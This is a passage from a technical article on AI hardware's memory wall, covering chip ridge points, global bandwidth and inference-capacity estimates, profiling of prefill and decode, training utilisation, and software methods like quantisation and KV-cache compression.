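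Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, will probably raise the 4-bit ridge point again. Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for Rubin, over five times the B200's figure. Eight HBM4 stacks at the maximum bandwidth in Ma and Patterson's table would supply 16.4 TB/s, about twice the B200's. The ridge point would then rise from 1,125 operations per byte to about 3,050. Even if Nvidia ran the memory a third faster than that maximum, the ridge point would still double. The increase would be smaller if the advertised speed depends on skipping zeros, as Nvidia's headline figure for the H100 did.

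### Shorter numbers need fewer bytes

Operations per number read from memory are a fairer measure than operations per byte for comparing chips that use different number formats. The B200's ridge point of 1,125 in 4-bit arithmetic looks almost four times as bad as the H100's 295 in 16-bit only because a 4-bit number takes up a quarter of the space. In 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one number from memory. The figure is the same in 8-bit, because the chip calculates twice as fast and also reads twice as many numbers per second. For the B200 it is about 560 at either 4 or 16 bits.

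Halving the length of the numbers therefore raises FLOP/s without widening the gap, if the program also stores them in the shorter format. A program that calculates in 8 bits but keeps 16-bit numbers in main memory moves as many bytes as before.

Epoch AI estimates that the H100's matrix units run about 7 times faster than the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed with TF32, a 19-bit format that programs use in place of 32-bit numbers. They run about 15 times faster with 16-bit numbers and about 30 times faster with 8-bit integers. The first gain, to 7×, comes mostly from special circuits and widens the gap between arithmetic and memory, because the data a program must read does not shrink comparably. The next two steps each double the speed but also halve the bytes, so they add little to the gap.

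### Links between chips

The trend for interconnects depends even more on what one measures. According to Epoch, PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its accelerators, went from 32 GB/s in 2011 to 128 GB/s in 2023. That is a 4× increase, or about 1.3× every two years. Over the same 12 years, 32-bit arithmetic grew about 37× at Epoch's rate. But by then, makers of large accelerators had given them dedicated links. Nvidia's NVLink on the H100 is 28× as fast as PCIe was in 2011, which works out to about 1.7× every two years. Gholami and colleagues' rate of 1.4× lies between these two.

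By the more favourable measure, links nearly kept pace with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic but fell far behind the matrix units. Dedicated links also connect each chip to only some of the others in a data centre. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists eight H100s per NVLink group, and traffic beyond the group travels over a slower network.

### What the world's chips add up to

A laboratory that needs more memory bandwidth can buy more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has reached 70 million TB/s and grown 4.1× a year. Bandwidth per chip grew less than 1.2× a year in Epoch's 2023 study. Most of the growth in the total came from shipping more chips, which the memory wall does not limit.

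Epoch AI calculated the total by multiplying its estimates of quarterly shipments by each chip's bandwidth, for chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. The hardest part was separating the H100 from the H200, which Nvidia's accounts combine. Epoch modelled the changeover as an S-shaped curve and fitted it to six pieces of public evidence, such as press reports of H200 inventories. After accounting for chips sold in several versions, it estimates growth of between 4.0× and 4.5× a year. The total counts chips shipped, some of which companies may never have switched on.

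Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. That is slower than the estimated growth in total bandwidth, the reverse of the memory wall, but the specifications above make this doubtful. In Epoch's shipment data, the A100 and its export version made up about four-fifths of the capacity shipped in 2022, although the data include Google's chips only from the end of that year. An A100 has just under a third of an H100's peak speed and up to 2.3 TB/s of bandwidth, or as much as 7 TB/s per H100-equivalent. Later chips have less bandwidth per H100-equivalent: 3.35 TB/s for the H100, 4.8 for the H200 and about 3.5 for the B200. If the two estimates covered the same chips and dates, bandwidth should have grown more slowly than arithmetic, unless other makers' chips reversed the pattern. The discrepancy may arise because a cumulative total that starts near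 zero grows very quickly at first, so its average growth rate depends heavily on the starting date.

Growth in computing power has also slowed since the early years. Juniewicz and You (2026) find in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter surged in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024.

### The Inference Performance Index

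Epoch calls total HBM bandwidth a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models. It is rough because serving also depends on arithmetic, memory capacity and links. Jason Li of Epoch built the Inference Performance Index, which takes all of these into account, and uses it to compare chips in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes the index as scoring chips in equivalents of the GB300, a late Blackwell chip.

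According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps and keeping a long history between them. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the KV cache and adds about 1,000 new tokens. The calculation accounts for arithmetic speed, memory capacity and bandwidth, link speed, and whether the chip can calculate with short number formats.

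For a model shaped like Llama 3 70B, one such context would take 86 GB in 16-bit numbers, more than the H100's memory can hold. Many models store less per token, but the chip still does little arithmetic for the new tokens compared with the amount of history it has to hold and reread.

The index rates one GB300 at eight times an H200, though no single specification improved that much. The B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, has about 2.3 times the H200's 8-bit speed, 1.7 times its memory bandwidth and 1.3 times its memory capacity. Blackwell chips also gain from calculating in 4 bits, which doubles their speed again, and from NVLink, which can connect 72 of them, compared with eight chips of the earlier generation.

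The size of the linked group matters because a model's weights take up a fixed amount of memory, so each chip in a larger group holds a smaller share of them. A model with 1.6 trillion weights at 4 bits each takes up 800 GB. Eight H200s with 141 GB each have 1,128 GB in total, which leaves 41 GB per chip for KV caches (the stored data for users' conversations). A group of 72 chips with 180 GB each has 12,960 GB, which leaves 169 GB per chip after one copy of the weights. Memory per chip has grown 1.3×, while the room for KV caches per chip has grown 4×. More than eight H200s can be connected, but over slower links.

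Li applied the index to Epoch's sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for agentic work grew 4.6× while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. According to the iXBT article, this growth was from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, and the 90% range for the agentic figure is 4.2× to 5.1×. Blackwell chips account for most of the difference between the two growth rates. By mid-2026 they made up about half of the world's peak 8-bit capacity but 73% of its agentic capacity, with Google's TPU v7 at about 14%. Blackwell therefore has about 2.7 times as much agentic capacity per unit of peak 8-bit arithmetic as the other chips combined.

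These figures come from a hardware model that leaves out software maturity. When Epoch checked the index against a real AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300's throughput was about half what the index predicted. If every chip falls short by the same proportion, the growth rate does not change. If only the GB300 does, its contribution to agentic capacity (about 47%, counting the closely related B300) should be halved. Growth then drops to roughly 3.5×, which is still faster than growth in arithmetic, assuming that few of these chips were in the stock a year earlier.

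The jump may not repeat, since Epoch expects growth to slow and rates the Rubin chip at about 2.2 times a GB300. Rubin's advertised 4-bit speed is more than three times the GB300's, so the gain on this workload would again be smaller than the gain in arithmetic speed, consistent with the memory wall.

### From specifications to programs

When the ridge point rises, very few programs switch from compute-bound to memory-bound as a direct result. In figures from Kiyawat and colleagues for Llama 2 7B, multiplications by weights do about 700 FLOPs per byte in prefill and 8 in decode with eight users. Prefill is therefore compute-bound and decode memory-bound on both the A100 and the B200, and the ridge point would have to reach about 700 to make this prefill memory-bound. Between the A100 and the H100, only programs with an intensity between about 135 and 295 FLOPs per byte switched. Hardware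 specifications can't tell us how much of the world's deep learning falls in that range.

Programs that were already memory-bound speed up only as fast as bandwidth grows. Whether that matters depends on how much time they take, which Gholami and colleagues measure by profiling after examining the trends.

Improvements can also exceed what specifications suggest. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two Blackwell racks of 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights. It calculates that the specifications allow the newer rack at most 1.5 times the speed, and each GPU costs 1.2 times as much per hour ($2.65 against $2.21), so the gain per dollar should not exceed 1.25×. The largest measured gain was 2.31×. SemiAnalysis attributes the excess to memory capacity, which limits how the work can be divided among the GPUs.

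Hardware with the same peak FLOP/s and memory bandwidth can also produce very different speeds depending on how many requests it handles at once. In November 2026, MLCommons, an industry benchmarking body, published results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, Nexithon Technologies reports, but each user received only 32 tokens per second, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests, a system of the same type produced 804 tokens per second in total and 161 for each user.

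## What measurements of running models show

The roofline gives the highest speed a program could reach on a chip. Engineers profile the program to find out how close it comes to that speed and what limits it. They run it and record how long each operation takes and, if the chip's counters allow, how much data it moves.

Gholami and colleagues profiled three language models on an Intel Gold 6242 server processor, running one sequence at a time with 8-bit numbers. BERT-Base and BERT-Large process a whole text in one pass, while GPT-2 decodes one token at a time. GPT-2 and BERT-Base are almost the same size and do almost the same number of FLOPs for a text of the same length, but GPT-2 was much slower. It was even slower than BERT-Large, which does more arithmetic. It also moved orders of magnitude more data.

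The byte counts assume that the cache can hold both matrices in each multiplication, so real traffic may have been higher. The test also does not separate the effect of memory bandwidth from that of the fixed overhead of starting a pass through the network, which GPT-2 incurs for every token. Gholami and colleagues limit their conclusion to small batches and note that it may not hold for large ones, or for tasks such as summarising long documents, where most of the work is prefill.

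Memory also limits training, but in a different way. In *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020), Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues timed the training of BERT-Large on an Nvidia V100 in batches of eight 512-token sequences. They sorted the operations in one of the model's layers into three classes.

| Operations | Share of FLOPs | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplications | 99.80% | 61.0% |
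| Normalisation (rescaling numbers to a standard range) | 0.17% | 25.5% |
| Steps applied to one number at a time | 0.03% | 13.5% |

Per FLOP, the last two classes together took about 320 times as long as matrix multiplication, because they do very little with each number they fetch. Doubling the speed of the matrix multiplications would have cut training time by about 30%, and doubling the speed of everything else would have cut it by about 20%. These figures support a weaker claim than Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that training "has now become memory-bound". A better arrangement of the data in memory sped up some of the multiplications by as much as 52%, so these had not been running at the limit of the arithmetic units. Together, the researchers' changes made training the whole model 1.19 times as fast.

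Training programs now routinely merge the small steps to keep numbers on the chip between them, so the 2020 breakdown probably overstates how much time those steps take today.

### How much of its peak speed a training run uses

Reports on large training runs usually give one number, model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), instead of a breakdown. MFU is the number of FLOPs the model needed for the tokens it processed, divided by the number the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. Ivanov and colleagues cite 30% for Megatron, a well-tuned training program from 2019.

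Recent figures range from well below that to nearly twice as much. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, reached 56% on H100s. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of Romanian language models, reached 48% to 52% on four H100s for models of 0.56 to 3.2 billion weights. *EngGPT2* (2026) averaged about 21% on up to 512 GPUs, with peaks of 31%. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips when the run was going smoothly. Scale alone does not explain the low figures, since *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 35% on 12,288 GPUs.

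The Beam report gives the most detailed account of where the time went. Pretraining took 21.9 days, and 77% of that time went into steps that contributed to the final model. Reflection AI used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. The job also had to recover from 103 interruptions, whose causes included power faults, failed network cards and expired login credentials. It typically took 9.7 minutes to reach the next training step and another 50 minutes to return to 95% of full speed. In 19 cases, the job crashed again before regaining its speed. Engineers relaunched the run for the last fifth of the steps with better fault detection and other fixes, and the productive share of the time rose to 92%.

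Utilisation averaged 18% over the steps that ran, including the slow ones after each restart. Multiplying that by 77% suggests that the final model received about 14% of the arithmetic the chips could have done. An estimate from the token count is similar. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens and uses 23.4 billion weights for each. At the usual six FLOPs per weight per token, its training used about 13% of the arithmetic that 6,144 chips could do in 21.9 days.

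### Why low utilisation does not prove a memory limit

Failures lower the yield of a run, but even between them utilisation was only 21%, partly because of how work shared the chip. One normalisation routine in Beam's training program occupied so many of the GPU's cores that the routines exchanging data with other chips had to wait. Engineers replaced it with another version, which shortened each step by 10% with the same memory and links.

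Limited memory capacity, as well as limited bandwidth, can lower utilisation. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many sub-networks (the experts) and sends each token through only a few. If unusually many tokens in a batch go to the experts on one chip, the intermediate results kept for the backward pass can exceed that chip's memory and crash the program.

Zhai and colleagues measured how unbalanced steps affected utilisation on 512 GPUs with a model of 423 billion weights. With memory settings that suited an average step, utilisation (MFU) was 30.0%. But about 2.9% of steps were clearly unbalanced, and restarting after a crash took 284 seconds, as long as 16 normal steps. If every unbalanced step had caused a crash and the engineers had restarted with the same settings each time, average utilisation would have been about 20%. Settings that were safe for every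 step gave a steady 24.6%. With these settings, the chips discarded intermediate results and recalculated them later, which keeps the arithmetic units busy but doesn't count towards MFU.

Small models lose time to overhead. The smallest Neurograf model, with 160 million weights, processed about 664,000 tokens per second, almost 15 times as many as the largest, which has 6 billion weights. But the smallest model's utilisation was far below that of the mid-sized models, mostly because of fixed overhead, according to the paper.

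The peak speed used in the calculation can also mislead. *Deep Ignorance* reports 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100, which is 56% of the advertised peak but 70% of the 794.5 trillion that the paper cites as the most an H100 achieves when only multiplying matrices. *LLMQ* (2025) measured about three-quarters of the advertised speed when multiplying two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices on an Nvidia L40S, although arithmetic alone should limit a multiplication of that size under the roofline formula. The same test on a cheaper desktop card reached up to 108% of the supposed peak.

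Measured utilisation also depends on which FLOPs are counted as useful. When Reflection AI trained Beam on longer texts after pretraining, utilisation fell to 13.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. The formula used to calculate utilisation leaves out the arithmetic that attention does between tokens. That arithmetic was only about 2% of the total in pretraining, but its share grows with the length of the text, so part of the fall may come from the formula and not from the chips.

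*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) offers a better way to interpret such numbers by also measuring memory bandwidth utilisation. Arithmetic utilisation divided by bandwidth utilisation equals the program's arithmetic intensity divided by the chip's ridge point. On Nvidia's H20, the ridge point is 74 FLOPs per byte, and decode for 64 users at once does about 11. If that program uses 80% of the memory bandwidth, it can use only 12% of the arithmetic capacity, as expected for a memory-bound program. If most of the bandwidth were also unused, something else would be limiting the program. A training run's 21% arithmetic utilisation is compatible with either case.

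Outside language models, utilisation can be far lower still. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured 1.43% utilisation when six Nvidia A800 GPUs were used to train a model that ranks videos for recommendation. The paper calls this common for models made up mostly of large lookup tables that do little matrix arithmetic. The timing includes data loading, so the figure does not isolate the effect of GPU memory.

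### Prefill and decode on real GPUs

In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025), Wang, Xiao and colleagues profiled four models on Nvidia A100s with vLLM, a program for serving language models. When Llama 3 8B answered 16 chat requests, the GPU's cores executed instructions in only 27% of cycles in prefill and 24% in decode. Despite the similar percentages, the cores were waiting for different things in the two phases.

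In prefill's matrix multiplications, about 39% of the stalls came from waiting for the result of an earlier instruction, 37% from full arithmetic units and 24% from waiting for memory. In decode, full arithmetic units accounted for only 3% to 4% of the stalls, and waiting for memory became the most common cause overall, though not in every operation. In some of decode's matrix multiplications, up to 51% of the stalls came from waiting for earlier instructions, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a shortage of registers, the small storage slots inside each core.

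Wang and colleagues also found that the arithmetic intensity of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, fell from about 95 FLOPs per byte in prefill to about 8 in decode. The prefill figure is below the A100's ridge point of at least 135, so prefill is mildly memory-bound under the roofline model, but the stall counts suggest that arithmetic is the limit. The evidence that decode is memory-bound is much clearer.

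Tests that change one resource at a time also suggest that memory bandwidth limits decode more than prefill. In *RAPID-Serve* (2026), decode ran at a similar speed with half of the GPU's computing resources. *SPAD* (2025) instead cut the memory bandwidth of a simulated H100 by a quarter. Prefill took only 8% longer, compared with 34% for a fully memory-bound program, which suggests that bandwidth limited about a quarter of prefill's time. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) reports that decode keeps HBM near its peak bandwidth throughout, while prefill reaches the peak only briefly. Shrinking the chip's L2 cache to a sixteenth of its size raised prefill's memory traffic by up to four times and left decode's almost unchanged, as Kung's result for matrix-vector products would predict. All three papers propose a system that exploits the difference between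 the phases, which is a reason to choose workloads where that difference is large.

The difference between prefill and decode in bytes needed per FLOP may be shrinking for some models. According to *FengHuang* (2025), decode in the Qwen3 model needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per FLOP as prefill, but prefill has been moving towards the memory limit as models become sparser. In a mixture of experts, fewer tokens go through each expert, so the chip does less arithmetic with each weight it reads.

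Adding chips increases memory bandwidth but does not always speed up decode. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-32B on one A100 with 64-token prompts and 128-token answers, and it produced 22.2 tokens per second, or one every 45 milliseconds. Reading the model's 64 GB of weights takes at least 28 milliseconds at the A100's bandwidth, so each token took about 1.6 times the minimum set by memory bandwidth. Splitting every layer across four GPUs quadrupled the total bandwidth, but throughput fell to 18.6 tokens per second, and communication took up more than 60% of decode time. Some of these GPUs exchanged data over PCIe instead of NVLink. With 4,096-token prompts and 16-token answers, splitting the layers across two GPUs cut prefill from 1.24 to 0.66 seconds and raised throughput by 37%.

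Bi and colleagues compared tasks with short and long prompts and answers on small devices. An Apple M1 Pro was deep in the memory-bound region with a short prompt and a long answer, and came closest to the ridge point with a long prompt and a short answer. They attribute this to attention over a longer context, which adds arithmetic to each decode step. That explanation seems doubtful, because a longer context also makes the chip read more bytes from the KV cache, and it does only about one FLOP for each. A simpler explanation is that their end-to-end times include prefill. They measured only the times and estimated the FLOPs and bytes from formulas, so the positions on their roofline are partly theoretical.

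### Long answers and reinforcement learning

Whether a service is mostly compute-bound or memory-bound depends on the balance between reading prompts and writing answers. Kiyawat and colleagues timed Llama 2 7B on an H100. With 32-token answers, memory-bound multiplications took most of the time only when the prompt was also about 32 tokens long. With 2,048-token answers, these multiplications took a large share of the time at every batch size.

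Wang and colleagues found that prefill took longer than decode once prompts passed about 2,000 tokens, for a 7-billion-weight model writing 128-token answers. They must have processed requests in batches, because by their own measurements prefill for one 2,000-token prompt takes about 62 milliseconds, whereas reading the weights 128 times takes at least 0.8 seconds. Prefill time adds up across the prompts in a batch, while all the requests share each decode step. In the energy tests, however, prompt length made little difference. With 256-token answers, lengthening the prompt from 16 to 2,048 tokens left the energy almost constant at about 440 joules, while each additional output token used about 1.7 joules.

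A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens of working before it answers, which shifts the balance towards decode. Reinforcement learning shifts it further, and other measurements of rollout time fall within the range given earlier. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026), generation took 65% to 72% of each training step. In *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding in Large-Scale, Long-Context RL Post-Training* (2026), it took 66% to 73% on mathematics problems and 56% on an office task where the model also used software tools. In *RollPacker* (2025), on a task where a second model graded the answers, generation took 71% of the time, grading 7% and training 22%. If generation takes 70% of a step and is entirely memory-bound, doubling the bandwidth would make the step about 1.5 times as fast.

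*SortedRL* (2026) attributes the slowness of generation mainly to HBM bandwidth, but unequal answer lengths also matter. In one training step with Llama 3.1 8B, measured in *EfficientRollout* (2026), about 99% of the answers were complete after 30 seconds, but the last one took 123 seconds. The chips therefore spent three-quarters of the time on the last 1% of the answers. Decode is most memory-bound when so few answers remain. Faster memory would shorten this period, but so would giving the idle chips other work.

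Reflection AI avoided this wait when it applied reinforcement learning to Beam by having some chips generate answers continuously while others updated the weights. The run used about 10,500 GB300 chips for about four weeks, with 3.9 to 5.4 chips generating for every chip that trained. Generation therefore took roughly 80% of the chips, or about 235,000 chip-days, which is about 1.7 times the 135,000 used for all of Beam's pretraining. Decode accounted for only part of that time, because the generating chips also processed prompts and tool output, and kept space reserved for conversations while the tools ran.

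### What a profile can settle

A profile can identify what limits one model on one chip with one version of the software. Beam's engineers cut a tenth of their step time by replacing one routine, and a profile taken beforehand would have shown a limit that the replacement removed.

Profiling tools also limit what measurements can show. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the figures available on eight types of accelerator. The tools used on Nvidia and AMD GPUs reported how busy the processor was but not how much of the memory bandwidth it used, and the definition of "busy" varied between makers. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) warns that in memory-bound work the "GPU utilisation" figure can stay high while MFU drops. An operator watching only that figure could mistake a chip waiting for memory for one working at full speed.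 Power draw offers a rough check. Golden and colleagues found that Nvidia GPUs drew only 45% to 60% of their rated power in decode, which is consistent with idle arithmetic units but does not show what they were waiting for.

Wang and colleagues used fixed batches in their laboratory profiles to exclude the effects of requests arriving irregularly. A live service has to handle irregular arrivals, and its batches may be smaller than its memory would allow.

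A profile also cannot show what a faster system would be worth. If Beam's chips had generated answers twice as fast, Reflection AI could have finished sooner or generated twice as many in the same time. Testing the model does provide evidence about the value of more hardware. Reflection AI reports that Beam's capabilities kept improving as the company spent more computation on reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau.

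## What software changes achieve on the same chip

Profiles suggest that decode spends most of its time waiting for memory. Engineers can test this by rewriting a program to move fewer bytes and running it on the same chip. The new program should be faster if memory is the limit, but not if arithmetic is. For each token, decode reads one user's KV cache and a share of the weights (the weight bytes divided by the batch size). Most of the methods below shrink one of these two amounts, but they reduce accuracy or add arithmetic or communication.

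### Fewer bytes of weights

Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits. A simple version records one scaling factor for a block of weights and rounds each weight to one of the 16 values that 4 bits can represent. Patel and Singh describe two refinements that lose little accuracy at 3 or 4 bits. GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for rounding errors, and AWQ protects the small share of weights that multiply the largest inputs. Intermediate results are harder to round. In models with more than about 6.7 billion weights, a few of these numbers are around 100 times larger than typical ones, and a scaling factor that fits them leaves little precision for the rest.

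According to Gholami and colleagues, running a model in 4 bits cuts memory use and latency by up to 8× with minimal impact on accuracy, but going below 4 bits is much harder. Eightfold is the expected saving when 32-bit numbers are reduced to 4 bits. A model already stored in 8 bits can only halve its weight traffic by moving to 4 bits.

Total output can rise by much more than that, because smaller weights leave memory for more users. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model on an H100, 8-bit weights left room for seven users with 4,096 tokens each, and the chip could produce at most 295 tokens per second. At 4 bits the weights take 35 GB, 33 users fit, and the limit rises to about 1,390 tokens per second.

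Pruning, another way to reduce the memory that weights take up, deletes some of them. Gholami and colleagues put the practical limit at about 30% of the weights when removing whole neurons and 80% when removing individual weights. Beyond that, accuracy often drops sharply. Removing scattered weights also makes memory accesses irregular, which GPUs handle poorly.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose staff wrote the paper. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training takes about 250 billion FLOPs per token, compared with 394 billion for a conventional model with 72 billion weights and 2,448 billion for one with 405 billion. Using fewer weights per token also reduces memory traffic enough that, for a single user, the full model runs at nearly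 20 tokens per second on a server that has a consumer GPU and costs about $10,000.

The saving is smaller for a service with many users. Any token may need any expert, so the chips must store all 671 billion weights. Each token goes to 8 of the 256 specialised experts in a layer, so an expert receives one token in 32 on average. An operator therefore needs a batch 32 times as large to reuse each expert's weights as often as those of a conventional model.

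Tokens must also travel to the chips that hold their experts. Zhao and colleagues calculate how fast DeepSeek's model could generate text with 50 GB/s network cards if each chip handles 32 tokens. In every layer, each token goes to nine experts (eight chosen for it and one shared by all tokens) as about 7,000 one-byte numbers, and the results come back at two bytes per number. This exchange takes 121 microseconds. DeepSeek alternates between two batches, with one computing while the other communicates, so each layer takes 242 microseconds and all 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds, which gives each user 67 tokens per second. With 900 GB/s links, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second. Both figures are calculated rather than measured, but the gap suggests that a mixture of experts can shift the limit from memory to the links between chips.

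### Several tokens from one pass

A decode pass normally produces one token per user. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, as if they were a very short prompt. The program keeps the predictions before the first wrong one and replaces that one with the main model's token. Reading the weights and the user's KV cache once can then produce several tokens.

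DeepSeek-V3 uses one extra layer to predict an additional token in each pass. The prediction is right 80% to 90% of the time, so each pass should yield 1.8 to 1.9 tokens. Zhao and colleagues report that generation was 1.8 times as fast, but that the method slightly lowers the system's total throughput.

Each additional guess in a run adds less than the one before. If each guess had an 85% chance of being right once the earlier ones were, five guesses would yield about 4.2 tokens per pass, but the fifth would be useful only 44% of the time. Checking a wrong guess slows a memory-bound chip very little, because its arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, but on a busy chip with a large batch it takes arithmetic away from other users. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a later model, describes software that makes five guesses, estimates how likely each is to be accepted and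 decides how many to check according to the load on the servers.

### Smaller KV caches

Designers have reduced every factor in the formula for the KV cache's size except the length of the conversation.

Attention heads can share keys and values to shrink the key-value cache. A model shaped like Llama 3 70B has 64 attention heads per layer, and if each stored its own keys and values, the cache would take 2.6 MB per token. In multi-query attention, all 64 heads share one set, which makes the cache 64 times smaller but reduces quality somewhat. Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which groups of heads each share a set. Llama 3 uses eight groups.

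DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention instead learns to compress the keys and values of all heads into one short list of numbers and stores only that list. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per layer for each token, compared with 2,048 in the Llama design. Patel and Singh describe its quality as comparable to or better than attention without sharing, though it makes the model more complicated.

| Design | Cache bytes per token | Cache for a million tokens |
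|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B's shape, no sharing | 2,621,440 | 2,621 GB |
| Llama 3 70B's shape, grouped-query attention | 327,680 | 328 GB |
| Llama 3 70B's shape, multi-query attention | 40,960 | 41 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3, latent attention | 70,272 | 70 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3,600 | 3.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.9 GB |

The first four rows assume 16-bit numbers. The last two leave out a small cache of recent tokens, which does not grow with the conversation.

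*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) introduced attention layers that merge the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one. Some layers merge a few tokens and then read only the entries that look most relevant, while others merge many more and read all the merged entries. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the FLOPs per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs.

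V4.1-Flash goes further by sharing entries between layers, and its figure of 890 bytes per token follows from its published specifications. The first two of its 40 layers use only the last 128 tokens. The other 38 also use the whole conversation, but only four of them store entries for it, and the rest reuse the latest entries from an earlier layer. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for each token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. Each entry has 512 4-bit numbers that serve as both key and value. These take 288 bytes with scaling factors, and a short index key adds 68, so an entry takes 356 bytes and 2.5 entries take 890.

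The model also reads only part of what it stores. A layer compares its query with the index keys and then reads the 512 best-matching entries, though most layers reuse an earlier layer's selection. With a million tokens of context, the model reads less than 200 MB of index keys and selected entries per output token, while a model with Llama 3 70B's cache would have to read 328 GB.

This design can lose information. DeepSeek reports only marginal degradation from the 4-bit entries, but it kept the cache of recent tokens in 8 bits because that cache was sensitive to rounding. V4.1-Flash solves 74% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 54% for V4-Flash. It also has nearly twice as many weights and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of compression. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* warns that errors in selecting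 entries could still degrade answers in cases the company has not tested.

Smaller caches mainly increase the number of users a chip can serve. The table below continues the example of a 70-billion-weight model on one H100, with 4,096 tokens per user, assuming that the model still works well in the shorter formats.

| Weights | Cache | Users that fit | Tokens/s in total | Share of peak FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
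| 8-bit | 16-bit | 7 | 295 | 4% |
| 4-bit | 16-bit | 33 | 1,390 | 20% |
| 4-bit | 8-bit | 67 | 2,800 | 40% |
| 4-bit | 4-bit | 134 | 5,600 | 79% |

These are upper limits, as before. Halving the cache again would make this decode compute-bound. However, each user gets about 42 tokens per second in every row, because the operator always fills the 80 GB of memory and the chip takes 24 milliseconds to read it all. Faster answers require smaller batches, reading fewer weights per token, producing several tokens per pass, or more bandwidth.

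### Cheaper memory

When an AI agent pauses to run a tool or wait for its user, the service can move the agent's KV cache out of HBM and reload it later instead of reprocessing the whole conversation. DeepSeek keeps these caches on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours.

In V4, the caches of recent tokens took up nearly half of this storage, although they were useful for only minutes. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek moved them into a tenth of each server's ordinary memory, and the program rebuilds any that are missing. An exact rebuild would require rerunning 128 tokens for every layer, because each layer's window depends on the window in the layer below. DeepSeek instead reruns 128 tokens in total, which gives an approximate result, and reports a negligible effect on answers. Moving these caches and shrinking the main cache together cut the stored data to about an eighth of V4-Flash's.

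V4.1-Flash also has 196 billion weights in lookup tables, which are stored in the server's ordinary memory while the model answers users. The model reads only about 12 KB of them per token. The last few tokens determine which entries the model needs, so the program can fetch those entries in the background before the chip uses them.

Slower memory has its own limits. Zhao and colleagues note that loading caches from a server's ordinary memory can saturate its PCIe connection and delay the traffic between experts. Ma and Patterson add that flash memory, the kind in solid-state drives, wears out with repeated writing and takes microseconds to begin a read. They consider it suitable for weights and for documents that seldom change, but not for a cache that grows with every token. DeepSeek's drives hold caches between turns, while the working copy stays in HBM. Astera Labs, which sells hardware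 for attaching external memory, says customers are reconsidering how much HBM to put beside each chip now that external memory can hold KV caches (Wang and Chen, 2026, *Astera says customers are rethinking HBM needs for AI accelerators*).

### Reusing data already on the chip

Batching reuses the weights across users, and a program can also reuse numbers within a single step. FlashAttention, a widely used method from 2022, makes prefill attention compute-bound by keeping the table of scores out of main memory. For 32,768 tokens, that table takes 2.1 GB per head in 16 bits, while the queries, keys and values take only 25 MB. FlashAttention computes the table in small tiles that fit in SRAM, adds each tile's contribution to the result and discards the tile. The program must divide each row by the row's total, which is available only at the end of the row, so it keeps a running total for each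 row.

In a newer example, DeepSeek had to change the model as well as the program to minimise memory traffic. Its V4 models keep four parallel versions of each token's intermediate state and mix them between blocks, using coefficients calculated from that state. The original program moved the equivalent of 20 state vectors per token at each step because three separate routines each read the data. Merging the routines would reduce this to 14, but the program would still have to read the state twice, once to calculate the coefficients and once to apply them. DeepSeek therefore changed the model so that each block uses the coefficients from the previous block. The program then needs to read the state only once, and the traffic falls to 10, the minimum for this kind of mixing. DeepSeek describes the effect on quality as negligible.

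### Recomputing results and separating the phases

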